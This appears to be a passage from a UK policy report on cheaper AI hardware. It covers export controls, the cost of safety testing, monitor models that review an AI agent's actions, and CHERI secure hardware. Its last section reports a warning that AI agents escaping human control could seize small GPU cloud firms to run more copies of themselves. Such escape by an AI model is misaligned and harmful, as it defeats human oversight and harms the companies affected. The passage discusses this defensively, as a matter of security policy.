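Export controls on AI chips assume that advanced AI needs leading-edge chips that only a few factories can make. ARIA wants to rely less on those factories for economic reasons, but success would also weaken the controls. If Cluster 1 works well, a buyer who can't get new GPUs could run a capable model on old ones. Rules written for digital chips may also be hard to apply to optical processors, which compute with light.

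The controls would still have some effect. In the earlier comparison, eight old GPUs used about ten times as much electricity per token as two H100s, so a large service built from them would use enough power to be noticeable. Training a new model on old hardware is also much harder than running a finished one. The UK government can require export licences for British designs, and its licensing unit is advising chip companies on when they need them. The Lab could help officials keep the rules up to date by telling them early what each unusual rack can run.

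### Cheaper checks as well as cheaper use

Safety testing uses inference too. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 runs of a test, testers have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it in 1,000 runs, and need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. At 50p a run, those 30,000 runs would cost £15,000, or £1,500 if inference became ten times cheaper. Developers could then afford to look for many more rare faults.

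Monitoring could benefit even more. A company can have a second model read everything an AI agent does and flag anything that looks wrong. The monitor reads a lot and writes very little, so most of its work is prefill. Lumai's claims about Iris are most plausible for this kind of job. Defenders could also use cheap inference to search their own software for security flaws before attackers find them, though the attackers' searches would become cheaper too.

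*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) applies Jevons's reasoning to machine evaluation. It predicts that when evaluation becomes cheap enough, organisations will carry out checks they previously couldn't justify, so a rebound would be welcome here. But it warns that routine checks could become plentiful while difficult, high-stakes judgements stay scarce. Extra alarms are of little use to a company that has nobody qualified to investigate them, and cheaper chips won't train anyone to do so.

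Hardware can also improve security directly. The government's AI Hardware Plan includes £18 million, separate from the Lab's money, for research on secure hardware. The plan highlights CHERI, a British technology that makes a processor check whether a program is allowed to use each piece of memory it tries to access. This can block a common type of attack in which a fault in one program exposes other data, such as a model's weights. CHERI can't stop the hardware's owner from running a dangerous model.

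Security will matter more if cheap hardware spreads AI among many small operators, as CommonAI hopes. Nanos and colleagues raised concerns about security at smaller GPU cloud companies. They also quoted OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's warning that AI agents that escape human control could take over such a company to run more copies of themselves. A market with more providers would be less concentrated but have more companies to secure. Security features can slow a rack down or add to its price, so a startup has a reason to omit them when its hardware is being compared on cost. The Lab could prevent this by requiring equivalent protection on the experimental and commercial racks before measuring them.
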